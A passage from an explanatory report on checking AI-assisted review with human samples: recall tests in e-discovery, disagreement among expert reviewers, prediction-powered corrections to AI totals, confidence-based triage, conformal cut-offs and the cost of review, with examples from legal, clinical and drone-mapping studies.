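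### Misses outside the discard pile

A sample of the items the first pass discarded can't include relevant items that reviewers opened and wrongly rejected, which is why the Redgrave team's own check showed 100% recall.

The ACEDS article uses a hypothetical review of 5 million documents to illustrate the problem. Its author, Douglas Forrest, advises plaintiffs, who often benefit from stricter checks on the other side's search.

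| What happened to the documents | Documents | Sampled | Responsive in the sample | Estimated responsive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers accepted them | 250,000 | 500 | 450 | 225,000 |
| Reviewers rejected them | 750,000 | 500 | 200 | 300,000 |
| Nobody opened them | 4,000,000 | 2,000 | 40 | 80,000 |

A team that samples only the unopened documents has to assume that the reviewers made no mistakes. It would calculate recall as 250,000 out of 330,000, or 76%. With all three samples, recall is 225,000 out of 605,000, or 37%.

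The reviewers in Forrest's example are unusually bad. 40% of the documents they rejected were responsive, compared with only about 4% in the Redgrave review. But even at 4%, recall in Forrest's example would be 67%, nine points below the estimate from the discard sample. Reviewers reject so many documents that even a low error rate excludes many responsive ones.

O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review*, measured the gap in real litigation over the collapse of an Irish insurance company. Experienced barristers reviewed 169,000 documents with a commercial provider's active-learning tool, one group of requests at a time. They then read a sample of the discard pile. An independent reviewer read the same discard sample, and also judged a blind sample that included accepted, rejected and unopened documents. For the six groups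 of requests with complete results, the three methods gave these estimates of recall:

| Group of requests | Blind sample of all documents | Discard sample, original reviewers | Same discard sample, independent reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 94% | 94% |
| 3 | 69% | 89% | 98% |
| 4 | 54% | 40% | 54% |
| 5 | 24% | 40% | 32% |
| 7 | 42% | 67% | 93% |
| 9 | 55% | 91% | 40% |

The original reviewers' discard check overstated recall for five of the six groups, by 16 to 36 points, and understated it for group 4. O'Halloran and colleagues want lawyers to abandon the method. Part of their explanation is that reviewers expect to find nothing among the discards. The last two columns give this explanation mixed support. The independent reviewer found more misses than the original reviewers for groups 5 and 9, but fewer for groups 3, 4 and 7. For group 9, the recall estimate fell from 91% to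 40% when the independent reviewer read the same documents, which shows how much the estimate can depend on a few judgements.

Two of the five authors, Grossman and Cormack, own the trademark on a rival tool that did better in the study, which is a reason for caution about the comparison of tools. The blind spot in the discard check doesn't depend on their data, and Relativity acknowledges it in its customer guide, *Review validation statistics*: "Validation does not check for human error." Relativity's *Project Validation and Elusion Testing* describes another option in the software that draws its sample from all the documents. But reviewers don't reread the ones they have already coded, so it doesn't catch their mistakes either.

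A blind random sample of the whole collection does catch them, because someone judges every sampled item afresh. Comparing these judgements with the AI's flags gives the AI's recall, and comparing them with the final result gives end-to-end recall. The difference is the recall lost in human review. When sought items are rare, the team can sample each group separately, as Forrest does, and weight the results by group size. According to ACEDS, judges in two large American cases, one over assaults on Uber passengers and the other over insulin prices, rejected plans to sample only the discard pile and required samples from all three groups.

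The sample has to be drawn from everything that existed before any filter was applied. Grossman and Cormack give the example of keywords that keep 70% of the responsive documents, software that finds 70% of those, and reviewers who accept 70% of what the software finds. End-to-end recall is 34%, but a team that samples after the keyword search will measure 49%, because its sample excludes the documents the keywords missed. Similarly, a test of drone maps that samples from the file of building outlines can't count a destroyed house that was never in the file.

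### When the experts disagree

All these calculations assume that the person who judges the sample is right. Competent people often disagree on questions such as whether a document is relevant. Overlap, the score from the Redgrave reanalysis, measures how much they agree. If two lawyers each mark 100 documents as relevant and 50 are the same, together they marked 150 different documents, so their overlap is 50 out of 150, or 0.33.

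In the studies that Cormack and Grossman collected, the overlap between professional reviewers' judgments was only 0.16 to 0.35. Experts also disagree with their own earlier judgments. When a state archivist judged the same records at two different times, the overlap was 0.60 to 0.81, depending on the type of record.

Disagreement on this scale limits the recall anyone can achieve in a test. If two reviewers mark the same number of documents, an overlap of 0.35 means that each has a recall of about 52% measured against the other. An overlap of 0.16 means about 28%. Even the archivist's second reading would have a recall of only 75% to 89% measured against the first. Grossman and Cormack say that one competent review will typically find no more than about 70% of what another marks. So when a vendor reports a recall of 98%, either the question was unusually clear-cut or the standard was probably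 not independent, for instance because the same expert wrote the AI's instructions and judged the test.

Simple agreement can hide the problem. Suppose two lawyers each mark 10 of 1,000 documents, with no overlap. They still agree on 98% of the documents because they both rejected the same 980. The heart registry's abstractors also agreed on 98% of answers, but most of those questions had a definite answer in the chart, so their agreement means much more.

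The usual way to improve a reference standard is double coding, in which two people judge every item independently. They then settle their differences by discussion, as the heart registry's abstractors did, or a more senior person adjudicates. This catches items that one person misses but not those that both miss, because only disagreements are reviewed. It also doubles the reading. Ahmadia and colleagues recommend a two-step check that needs only one reviewer, who judges the items first without seeing the labels and then with the labels visible. The log of changed answers shows how firm the reviewer's judgements were, but the original label may also sway the reviewer. Using an adjudicator who doesn't know which answer came from the AI avoids that problem.

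### How a faulty standard changes the result

Errors in the standard can push measured recall in either direction. Take the earlier example of 10,000 drone images, 100 of which show a damaged roof. The AI finds 90 of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, so its true recall is 90%. The table shows what an evaluator would measure if the person who set the standard made different kinds of mistake:

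| Mistakes in the standard | Images the standard counts as damaged | Of these, flagged by the AI | Measured recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 90 | 90% |
| Misses 10 damaged roofs at random | 90 | 81 | 90% |
| Misses the same 10 roofs as the AI | 90 | 90 | 100% |
| Misses 10 at random and wrongly marks 1% of sound roofs | 189 | 86 | 46% |

Random misses in the standard do no harm on average, but shared misses make the AI look better than it is, and they are likely if some roofs are hard for anyone to judge from above. In the last row, an expert who wrongly marks only one sound roof in a hundred cuts the AI's measured recall by half, because sound roofs are so common that the 99 mistakes outnumber the real cases.

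This matters for discard samples, where nearly everything is irrelevant. In the sample of 1,500 documents, three mistaken "responsive" judgements would lower the recall estimate by ten points. A second person could easily reread the ten documents marked responsive, but rechecking only those can raise the recall estimate and not lower it. For a fair check, the second reader also has to look at some of the 1,490 documents that the first reader called irrelevant.

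Another approach is to accept that the standard is imperfect and compare the AI with people on equal terms. Grossman and Cormack suggest having two equally qualified teams judge the same sample independently. One team's answers serve as the standard and the other's as a control. If the AI-assisted review and the control team both have a recall of 65%, the review did as well as a careful human reading would have, even though 65% sounds poor. When they proposed this method in 2020, they knew of no one who had used it. Cormack and colleagues later argued similarly that recall estimates are useful only for comparing methods. That is too strong for a drone map or a laboratory value, where someone can often establish the truth by visiting the house or checking the original result.

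### What counts as one miss

Recall also depends on what the evaluator counts. In the heart registry study, the model got about 9% of individual answers wrong, or about 15 of the average patient's 169 answers, so probably almost no patient had a completely correct record. The error rate per answer is the relevant figure for a registry that corrects entries one at a time, but a doctor who relies on the whole record needs to know how many records are completely correct.

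Lawyers also have to choose which unit to count. If a collection holds 49 copies of one relevant memo and one copy of another, a search that finds only the 49 copies has a recall of 98% by document and 50% by distinct memo. In drone photographs of a crowded paddock, a detector that marks one sheep in every picture finds all the photographs with sheep but misses most of the animals. The sensible unit is the one somebody will act on, such as a building for an insurance payment or a street for a search team.

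The unit also affects how much evidence a test provides. Errors in answers about the same patient tend to occur together, for instance because one badly written note causes errors on several questions. The 4,214 registry answers therefore provide less evidence than 4,214 answers about different patients would. The standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of answers per patient and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. If the correlation were only 0.05, the registry answers would provide about as much evidence as 450 independent ones. Buildings on one drone map share the same light and resolution, so a test on many buildings from two maps in some ways has a sample size of two.

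Recall counts every miss equally, although some misses matter far more than others. Grossman and Cormack note that perhaps 70% or more of the responsive documents in a typical case resemble one another and may be only marginally important, while a few unusual ones can be vital. Suppose a review finds all 95 routine documents and misses all 5 crucial ones. Its recall is 95%, but this falls to 49% if each crucial document counts as much as 20 routine ones.

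People have to choose the weights, and they should do so before they see the results. A larger difficulty is that a random sample may contain no crucial items. If the sample has 20 responsive documents and 5% of such documents are crucial, the lawyers can expect to see only one. Grossman and Cormack therefore recommend reading the misses for patterns and searching the discard pile for the kinds of documents the review might have overlooked. Because this search isn't random, it can't give an error rate, but it may find a whole category of missing evidence. Ahmadia and colleagues report that in a 2023 case against the pharmacy chain Walgreens, a federal court in Illinois provided a worksheet for estimating both the number and the importance of the missed documents.

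### Testing again after a change

A test result applies only to the model, instructions and material that were tested. Ahmadia and colleagues advise teams to consider a new test if any of these changes substantially. On the drone map of Dekle Beach, a change in image resolution alone altered most of the labels. Human review can change too, and Forrest lists new coding instructions and reviewer turnover among the reasons a discard check can go wrong.

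Reusing old test items takes little effort and works well for comparing a new model with its predecessor, because both are tested on the same items. But once a team has used those items to improve its instructions, a good score on them no longer shows how well the AI will do on others. Ahmadia and colleagues recommend then drawing a fresh random sample and keeping the test documents from the person who writes the prompts. New material also needs a fresh sample, since results on old emails don't show how well the AI reads new chat messages.

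A team whose review fails a recall test may be tempted to keep testing until it passes. Suppose a review has a true recall of 70%, the target is 75%, and each test sample contains 73 sought items, as in the Redgrave study. The review would meet the target by chance about one time in five. If the team drew three fresh samples without improving the review, it would have nearly an even chance of passing at least once. The failed tests therefore belong in the record alongside the one that passed.

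## Correcting AI totals with a checked sample

An emergency manager may need to know how many buildings a storm damaged, or a hospital may need to know how many patients had a complication. Experts can check a random sample of the AI's results to measure its errors and correct its total, even though most of the individual errors stay undiscovered.

### Why mostly correct labels can give a bad total

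An AI's total is right only if its false alarms happen to equal its misses, and there is usually no reason why they should. Xie, Simpson and colleagues (2026), in *Multivariate Augmented Prediction-Powered Survival Inference for EHR Association Studies*, worked with the records of 1,026 cancer patients who had started a type of immunotherapy. Clinicians had reviewed every chart for two facts: whether the patient already had an autoimmune disease, and whether the treatment later caused an immune side effect. Software had also inferred both facts from diagnosis codes. This is a cruder method than a language model, but the arithmetic is the same. The last column follows from the error rates that Xie and colleagues report:

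| Fact | Patients labelled correctly | True number | Number according to the codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier autoimmune disease | 92.2% | 80 | about 42 |
| Immune side effect | 58.8% | 504 | about 777 |

The codes for autoimmune disease were correct for more than 90% of patients but produced a total about half the true number, because they missed 59 cases and wrongly added only about 21. The codes for side effects overstated the total by about 54%.

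### Adding the average difference

Suppose an AI marks 1,800 of 10,000 buildings as damaged. Experts then check a random sample of 400 and find 20 misses and 4 false alarms. If "damaged" counts as 1 and "undamaged" as 0, the experts' label minus the AI's is +1 for a miss, −1 for a false alarm, and 0 for a correct label. The differences across the sample add up to 16, an average of 0.04 per building.

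If the AI undercounts by 0.04 per building in a random sample, the best estimate is that it does so throughout the collection. Over 10,000 buildings that makes 400, so the corrected total is 2,200. As a formula:

corrected total = *A* + *N* × *d*

Here *A* is the AI's total, *N* is the number of items and *d* is the average difference in the sample. The AI labelled 94% of the sample correctly, yet its raw total was 18% too low.

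The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × *N* × *s* / √*n*, where *n* is the sample size and *s* is the standard deviation of the differences, a measure of how much they vary. Here *s* is about 0.242, so the margin is about 237 buildings.

The experts could also ignore the AI and scale up their own count. If 88 of the 400 buildings were damaged, they would again estimate 2,200, but with a margin of about 406. The margin is wider because damage varies from building to building much more than the AI's errors do. To get a margin of 237 without the AI, the experts would have to check about 1,175 buildings, nearly three times as many.

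Halving the margin of error takes about four times as much checking. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for choosing the sample size. When the AI's labels carry no information, these formulas reduce to the ordinary ones for a sample without AI.

### From survey sampling to prediction-powered inference

Survey statisticians have used this correction, called difference estimation, for about fifty years. They predict a value for everyone in a population from readily available information, such as census records, then measure the true value for a sample and add the average difference to the predictions. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) traces the formula to work by Cassel, Särndal and Wretman in 1976.

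Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues brought the idea to machine learning in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), where they call the correction term the "rectifier". Mozer argues that the literature on the method doesn't fully acknowledge its origins, though Angelopoulos and colleagues do say in their paper that their estimator of an average is the difference estimator. Their larger contribution was a general procedure that also corrects medians, other quantiles and regression coefficients.

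The method doesn't require the AI to be accurate. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) shows that the average prediction, plus the average of the true value minus the prediction, equals the average true value. An inaccurate AI therefore widens the margin of error but doesn't bias the corrected total.

A bad enough AI can make the margin wider than it would be without one. The diagnosis codes for immune side effects were wrong so often that adding the average difference to their total would give a margin about 17% wider than chart review alone. A later version of the method, PPI++, avoids this by weighting the AI's labels from 0 (ignored) to 1 (fully used), depending on how closely they follow the experts' answers. In the building example, the best weight is about 0.88, which narrows the margin only from 237 to 233.

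### Checking more where errors are likely

With a simple random sample, experts spend most of their time on easy items. Suppose the AI assigns low confidence to 2,000 of the 10,000 buildings, and these account for 80% of both its misses and its false alarms. The experts could check 200 of these buildings and 200 of the other 8,000. Each checked building would then represent 10 buildings in the low-confidence group or 40 in the other group. With these weights, the expected total is still 2,200, but the margin falls from 237 to about 187 for the same amount of work.

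Without the weights, the team would be treating the 400 buildings as a simple random sample, which would give the uncertain cases far too much influence and produce a total of about 2,650.

When the AI flags few items, experts can check all of them and only a sample of the rest. *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (Tang, Blasingame and colleagues, 2026) applies this design to software that looks for breast cancer recurrence in the records of 3,336 patients. Reviewers read every flagged chart and between 125 and 175 of the unflagged ones. If they read 150 out of 3,000 unflagged charts, for example, each recurrence they found there would count as 20. Tang and colleagues also used a pilot sample to decide whether to concentrate the remaining checks on high-risk patients. In their simulations, this helped when the software's misses clustered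 by risk and made little difference otherwise.

### Counting damaged buildings and birds

Counting errors tend to be largest in images with many objects. In *DISCount*, Perez, Maji and Sheldon (2023) therefore choose images for checking with probability proportional to the detector's count, a technique called importance sampling. They divide the human count by the detector's count for each chosen image, then multiply the average of these ratios by the detector's total.

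An example with two images shows why this is unbiased. Suppose the detector counts 90 damaged buildings in the first and 10 in the second, and the true counts are 60 and 20. The first image has a 90% chance of selection and gives an estimate of 100 × 60/90, or about 66.7. The second has a 10% chance and gives 100 × 20/10, or 200. Over many draws, the average is 0.9 × 66.7 + 0.1 × 200, or 80, which is the true total. An image in which the detector found nothing would never be selected, so Perez and colleagues add a small amount to any count of zero.

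DISCount was tested on 113 satellite images of Palu, Indonesia, after the 2018 tsunami, and on weather-radar images of birds leaving their roosts. The detectors' raw totals were off by roughly 136% for damaged buildings and 149% for birds. To reduce the error to 20%, DISCount needed about a third as many checked images (or days of radar data) as simple random sampling.

Perez and colleagues estimate a larger saving in labour, 9 times for the birds and 12 times for the buildings. They assume that a person only has to verify the detector's marks, which takes 9 seconds per object, compared with 34.5 seconds to draw and verify a new one. The threefold saving is the safer figure, because these timings come from a study of everyday photographs and the assumption is optimistic. Someone who only verifies marks won't count a building that the detector missed.

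The margins of error were less reliable than the totals. In the bird test, intervals that should have contained the true count 95% of the time contained it at most about 80% of the time. This may be because a small sample can easily leave out a rare high draw, such as the 200 in the two-image example, where most draws give 67.

*Active Measurement* (Hamilton, Lai and colleagues, 2025) improved on DISCount by retraining the detector as people label more images and by never choosing the same image twice. One test used a photograph of 12,486 tree swallows, cut into 1,426 tiles. After people had labelled 50 tiles, the method estimated 11,977 birds, give or take 1,076. A detector trained on 50 random tiles and used without correction had an average error of 33%.

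The radar test is a good reason to spend human effort on correcting the total as well as on improving the detector. The uncorrected total was off by 168% on average when the detector was trained on 10 labelled days from a station, and by 279% when it was trained on 40. The corrected estimate was off by 23% with 40 labelled days and by 6% with 200, which was about a quarter of the days in the study.

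### A correction in health records

*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) gives estimating the prevalence of a disease as a typical medical use. Software labels every patient, and reviewers read a subset of the charts. Xie and colleagues applied the same principle to the harder question of whether an earlier autoimmune disease raises the risk of immune side effects.

According to the diagnosis codes alone, patients with an autoimmune disease had 1.53 times the risk of other patients (95% confidence interval 1.12 to 2.09). But the full chart review showed no clear difference, with a ratio of 0.93 (0.67 to 1.29).

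Xie and colleagues then hid most of the reviewed labels to imitate a study with a small budget. With both facts checked for only 154 patients (about 15%), the corrected estimates were close to those from the full review. Compared with using the 154 charts alone, the correction narrowed the confidence interval by 6.0% for autoimmune disease and by 23.1% for one group of drugs.

Reviewers would need to read roughly 20 more charts to match the first gain and 106 more to match the second. *Leveraging LLMs for Structured Data Extraction from Unstructured Patient Records* (2025) reports a review time of about 30 minutes a chart, so the method would save about 10 hours in the first case and 53 in the second. The saving is probably smaller, because the method can also use patients for whom reviewers checked only one of the two facts. The gain is modest because the codes were inaccurate, and more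 accurate labels from a language model should save more time.

### When the correction fails

The experts' sample must be random, or the team must know each item's chance of selection. Charts reviewed because of a complaint don't qualify, nor do items the team used to improve its prompts.

A correction from one place may also be wrong for another. The AI in the building example has a recall of about 77% and wrongly flags about 1.3% of undamaged buildings. If both rates stayed the same, its total would be too high where damage is rare and too low where it is common:

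| Damaged buildings, out of 10,000 | AI's total | Correction needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 204 | −104 |
| 500 | 508 | −8 |
| 2,200 | 1,800 | +400 |
| 5,000 | 3,928 | +1,072 |

Adding 400 to the AI's total in a lightly damaged county would make a bad estimate much worse. Mozer points out that a similar problem arises if the provider updates the AI between the checked sample and the full run.

Companies sell clinical datasets that AI has extracted from patient records, but researchers who buy them often receive only summary accuracy figures and not the checked records behind those figures, according to *Bias-corrected Cox regression with AI-extracted covariates via calibration summary statistics* (2026). The paper develops a correction that uses those summaries. A buyer would still have to ask whether the company measured accuracy on similar patients.

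A correction that works for the whole collection can be wrong for its parts. Suppose the 10,000 buildings are split equally between two towns, and the AI undercounts by 400 in one and makes no net error in the other. Spreading the correction evenly adds 200 to each town, which makes the county total right but leaves the first town's total 200 too low and the second's 200 too high. Mozer shows that checking more buildings doesn't reduce this bias. The team has to calculate a separate correction for each town, with a wider margin of error because each town's sample is smaller.

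The method also treats the experts' answers as the truth. If the experts had overlooked 5 of the 20 misses in the sample, the corrected total would be 2,075 instead of 2,200, and the margin would narrow to about 212, so the estimate would look more precise but be less accurate. This is a realistic worry for subtle errors. *One note in three* cites a vendor's study of AI-written clinical notes in which clinicians working unaided found errors in 6.2% of the notes, while the vendor's automated reviewer flagged errors in 24.4% of the same notes. Some of the extra flags may be false alarms, but the size of the gap suggests that the clinicians missed some real errors.

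Rare events need large samples here too. If 20 of 10,000 patients have a complication, each miss the experts find in a random sample of 400 adds 25 to the total, which is more than the true number of cases. If the sample contains no errors, the formula gives a margin of error of zero. But by the rule of three, an error-free sample of 400 is still compatible with as many as about 75 errors among 10,000 items. For samples of unflagged patients that contain no misses, Tang and colleagues replace the formula with an exact upper limit on the number of missed cases.

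Finally, correcting the total doesn't correct the individual records. In the building example, the AI's list of 1,800 addresses still includes about 100 undamaged buildings and leaves out about 500 damaged ones. The experts have identified only 24 of these errors.

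## Choosing what the expert sees, and what it costs

An expert has to open an item to fix an individual error in it, and experts have time to open only some items. A team therefore needs a rule for choosing which items to open, and a way to tell whether the AI has saved any work after counting the work of checking its output.

### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose that reading one more document takes $4 of a lawyer's time, that overlooking a document that matters costs $2,000, and that the lawyer recognises 80% of such documents when reading them. If the chance that a document matters is *p*, reading it avoids an expected loss of *p* × 0.8 × $2,000, or $1,600 × *p*. The reading pays for itself if this is more than $4, which means *p* has to be above 4/1,600, or 0.25%. In general, an item is worth reviewing when

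*p* × *c* × *M* > *R*

where *c* is the share of important items that the reviewer catches, *M* is the cost of a miss and *R* is the cost of a review. The threshold for *p* is *R* / (*cM*). It moves a long way with the stakes:

| Cost of a miss | Threshold if reviewers catch 80% | Threshold if reviewers catch 40% |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | 25% | 50% |
| $200 | 2.5% | 5% |
| $2,000 | 0.25% | 0.5% |
| $20,000 | 0.025% | 0.05% |

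These thresholds can be hard to meet. In the earlier example of 500,000 documents, about 0.67% of the discard pile was responsive. If each miss cost $2,000, reading all 491,500 discarded documents would be worthwhile, because it would cost almost $2 million and avoid about $5.3 million in losses. At $200 a miss, the same reading would cost nearly four times what it saved. Reading part of the pile could still be worthwhile if there were a way to identify documents with more than a 2.5% chance of being responsive.

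The rule ignores the harm reviewers do when they change correct answers. If they did this to 0.5% of the correct items they opened, at $200 each time, each review would cost about $1 more, and the threshold would rise from 0.25% to 0.31%. A bigger problem is that nobody knows *p* for a particular item, so teams have to rely on proxies.

### What each signal catches and lets through

The most common way to choose what the expert sees is to use the AI's own confidence score and send every item below a cut-off for review. This catches errors on items with low scores, such as a blurred photograph or a vague note, but misses every error that scores above the cut-off.

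With abstention, the model applies the cut-off itself, and models tend to abstain too rarely. The model in the heart registry study declined 1% of the questions and got 9% wrong. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) cites similar evidence that medical models often answer even when abstaining is an explicit option. It also distinguishes abstaining to ask for a missing fact about the patient from abstaining to hand the case to a clinician. A model that can only decline sends both kinds of case to the expert, although a search of the record might supply the missing fact.

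A separate checker can select which answers to hold back. In *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026), a checker deferred 27.7% of about 5,000 predictions. The deferrals were well targeted, since about 62% of the deferred predictions were wrong, and accuracy on the rest was 84.4%, compared with 71.5% for the whole set. But the checker also accepted about 560 wrong predictions, so 11% of the full set would still be wrong even if people corrected every deferred error.

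Abstention can also affect the people who take over. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) reports that clinicians who knew the AI had abstained made significantly more false negatives.

Disagreement between models, or between repeated runs of one model, can expose errors that not every model or run makes. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*, Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig (2026) ran GPT-5.4 twice with the same instructions on 1,131 titles and abstracts to find research on the social meaning of gaze. The runs disagreed on 94 records, including 29 of the 316 that later proved eligible. A person who reviewed all 94 would therefore find about one eligible paper for every three records read.

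However, both runs missed the same 40 eligible records, so this method could never send them to a person. Each run missed about 55 records, and if their errors had been independent, only about 9 of those misses would have overlapped. Two human workflows in the same study also missed about 55 each, but only 6 overlapped. The comparison favours people somewhat, because both human workflows helped decide which papers got a full-text check, while only one of the two GPT-5.4 runs did. Still, running a model again is a poor substitute for a second human reader.

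Different models may share fewer errors. *Using full agreement across multiple large language models for title-and-abstract screening* proposes accepting a decision only when three models agree. People would decide the rest and independently screen 10% to 20% of the records to check the models. *Beyond human gold standards* found that stricter agreement rules pushed accuracy towards 100% but settled fewer abstracts, which leaves more for people to read.

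A fixed rule sends every answer of a certain type to a person, whatever the model's confidence. It can catch confident errors if the team knows where they occur. Oni, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication*, had GPT-5-mini decide when patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, had started a new line of therapy. A rule that sent clinicians only transplant-related treatment changes and repeats of the same drugs would have shown them 57% of the errors in 15% of the decisions.

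Fixed rules don't always save much work. Li and colleagues recommend that software validate dates and numbers in their ultrasound forms while people check every field that requires interpretation. But 176 of the 185 fields contain text or categories, so people would still check 95% of the form. A fixed rule also misses any type of error that nobody thought to list.

A random audit of the accepted items can find confident errors of any type, because the selection doesn't depend on the AI, but an audit of 2% of the items will find only about 2% of the errors. It is mainly useful for measuring how many errors remain and revealing patterns that a new fixed rule could target. By the rule of three, showing that fewer than 0.25% of the accepted items matter requires a random sample of about 1,200 in which none do. At $4 per item, reading that sample costs $4,800.

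### Calibration and the error curve

Confidence scores are calibrated if about 90% of the items with a score of 90% are correct, and the same holds for other scores. The cost rule needs calibrated scores because it compares a probability with a fixed threshold. A team that reviews the 1,000 least confident items only needs the scores to rank items well. A program that was right 90% of the time and gave every answer a score of 90% would have calibrated scores, but they would be useless for choosing what to review.

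Calibration depends on the material as well as the model. In *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains*, Shrestha and Kim (2026) used GPT-4.1 to extract facts from drug labels and chest X-ray reports. On most label sections, the model was right more often than its confidence scores implied. On the X-ray reports it was overconfident, so a cut-off chosen on the labels would have let through too many errors.

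The usual way to judge a score is to plot the error that remains against the share of items the AI handles alone. If people choose items for review at random, the remaining error rises in proportion to the share automated. With a good score, the error stays low as more items are automated, because people deal with the worst ones.

Oni and colleagues, who work for the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb, measured such a curve using 136 patients whose lines of therapy clinicians had already assigned. They simulated a review in rounds of seven patients. The aim was to reduce the share of patients with an uncorrected error to 5%:

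| How the simulation chose patients | Share of patients reviewed |
|---|---|
| At random | 81.9% |
| Lowest confidence reported by the model | 62.2% |
| Lowest confidence based on clinicians' earlier corrections | 44.6% |
| Only patients with an error (a perfect choice) | 29.8% |

The model's confidence scores were of limited use because 96% of them were 8 or more out of 10. The better method groups similar treatment changes and counts how often clinicians have overturned the model's decision. If they have overturned *e* of *n* similar decisions, and the starting estimate of the chance of error is *π*, the updated estimate is (*e* + 4*π*) / (*n* + 4). For example, with 6 of 16 decisions overturned and a starting estimate of 50%, the chance of error is 8/20, or 40%. For each patient, the software multiplies together the chances that each decision is right, then sends the cases with the lowest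 results to clinicians.

A real team would not have known the true error, so it could not have known to stop at 44.6%. It would have had to rely on the method's estimate, which typically fell to 5% only after clinicians had reviewed 56% of the patients. By then the true error was 2.1%. With the model's reported confidence, the estimate didn't reach 5% until they had reviewed 84%. Realistically, then, the method cuts the share of patients reviewed from 84% to 56%, which is a large reduction, but clinicians would still review more than half.

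These figures could easily change with new patients. In their simulations, Oni and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 patients from the same 136, so the narrow confidence intervals don't show how the method would perform elsewhere. They also assumed that the reviewing clinician was always right.

### What a conformal guarantee covers

Conformal methods choose a cut-off with a statistical guarantee, even if the score is badly calibrated. People first label a set of calibration examples. The software picks the cut-off that sends the fewest items to review while keeping errors on the examples below a target, with an allowance for chance. If new items come from the same population as the examples, their expected error rate will also be below the target.

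Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, use this to flag hallucinated sentences in medical summaries. A summary fails if it contains a hallucination the software didn't flag. With *k* failures among *n* calibration documents, (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1) must not exceed the target. A 15% target with 350 documents allows up to 51 failures. Across five kinds of document, the software flagged 8% to 24% of sentences, and 6% to 13% of summaries still had an unflagged hallucination.

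CARE also looks for omissions. It scores each source sentence for importance and for whether the summary covers it, then shows the reviewer the important sentences that seem to be missing. On one hospital's discharge records, CARE met its guarantee of keeping the average share of overlooked omissions below 15%, but it had to show reviewers 66% of the sentences to do so.

A guarantee can't make up for a model that is wrong too often. Suppose a model gets 24 of 100 items wrong and the target is 10%. Even if only wrong items went to people, 15.6 would have to go, leaving 8.4 errors among the other 84.4 items. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) gives the minimum share that must go to people as (*μ* − *α*) / (1 − *α*), where *μ* is the model's error rate and *α* is the target.

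In Shrestha and Kim's results on X-ray reports, the share of findings sent to people was well above this minimum. GPT-4.1 got about 20% of the findings wrong, and Llama 4 Maverick about 15%. For a target error rate of 10%, the formula gives minimums of 11% and 6%, but the method sent people 59.3% of GPT-4.1's findings and 19.6% of Llama's. Most of the extra review was needed because the scores did not separate right findings from wrong ones well. At a 5% target, people would have had to review every finding from both models.

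Even then, 12.4% of GPT-4.1's accepted findings and 13.0% of Llama's were wrong, so neither met the 10% target. Shrestha and Kim chose the most lenient cut-off that met the target on their calibration examples, without CARE's allowance for chance. So a buyer who sees the word "conformal" should still ask for the error rate on separate test items.

The guarantee is also an average, so the error rate in one category can exceed the target. On the drug labels, only 2.3% of the extracted facts were wrong overall, so a single cut-off with a 5% target accepted nearly all of them, including those in the section on use in children, where about a quarter were wrong. With a separate cut-off for each section, the method sent that whole section to human reviewers.

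The guarantee can fail when the material changes. In *ConformalGuard* (2026), a filter was calibrated on one collection of emails to wrongly flag at most 1% of legitimate messages, but it flagged 2.1% of them in another collection. Kotte moved cut-offs between datasets in 16 cases where the model's error rate on the new data was above the target, and the results missed the target in 14 of them. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) shows that the guarantee can also fail when the classes become more or less common. A drone team that moved from a wrecked coastline to a lightly damaged county would therefore need to label some local buildings and set the cut-off again.

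The guarantee covers errors as the calibration labels define them, and in CARE, GPT-5 supplied those labels. Bedi and colleagues also checked the omissions in a small set of consultation summaries using labels from two clinicians instead. The average share of omissions overlooked was 6.7% using one clinician's labels and 21.0% using the other's, compared with the target of 15%.

### Measuring the burden

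A workflow that sends few items to people can still take a lot of their time. Each common measure of review burden leaves something out:

| Measure | How to calculate it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Share reviewed | Items people open, divided by all items | How long each one takes |
| Reviews per true find | 1 divided by precision | Items the AI missed |
| Minutes per item | Time from opening an item to deciding on it | Set-up and validation |
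| Correction time | Minutes spent fixing an error, times the share of items with one | Time spent confirming correct items |
| Total hours | Set-up, checking, correction and validation added together | Computing and licence costs |

*Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews of randomized controlled trials* calls the second measure the "number needed to read". The target for Stanford's infection screen is one confirmed infection in ten flags, which is a number needed to read of 10.

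Total hours is the fairest measure for comparing an AI workflow with manual work, but studies often report only part of it. *RTHistory*, which describes a tool that compiles cancer patients' radiotherapy histories, compares the time manual work took, measured by stopwatch, with the software's running time. Nobody formally measured how long people took to launch the tool and review its report.

*Translating evidence into practice* estimates that screening a patient for a clinical trial takes 20 minutes by hand, while the automated version needs about four hours of set-up. On those figures, the AI breaks even on time after 12 patients. If someone spent 5 minutes checking each result, the break-even point would be 16 patients. If the team also spent 100 hours screening 300 patients by hand to validate the system first, it would be 416. A hospital that screens thousands of patients would still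 save time, but a small study might not.

Validation can easily take longer than set-up. The Redgrave study reports 18 hours for writing criteria, against 1,123 hours for human review, but the 18 hours don't include the time the expert spent reading 1,000 sample documents.

*Large Language Model Versus Manual Review for Clinical Data Curation* includes validation and reports about 96 physician hours for 1,734 breast cancer cases with AI, compared with 1,025 hours for 1,336 cases by hand, or about 3 minutes a case instead of 46. But the two groups of doctors worked on different patients three years apart, and only the manual group had to work directly in the hospital's record system, so the AI may not account for the whole difference.

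### A screening study with people and AI side by side

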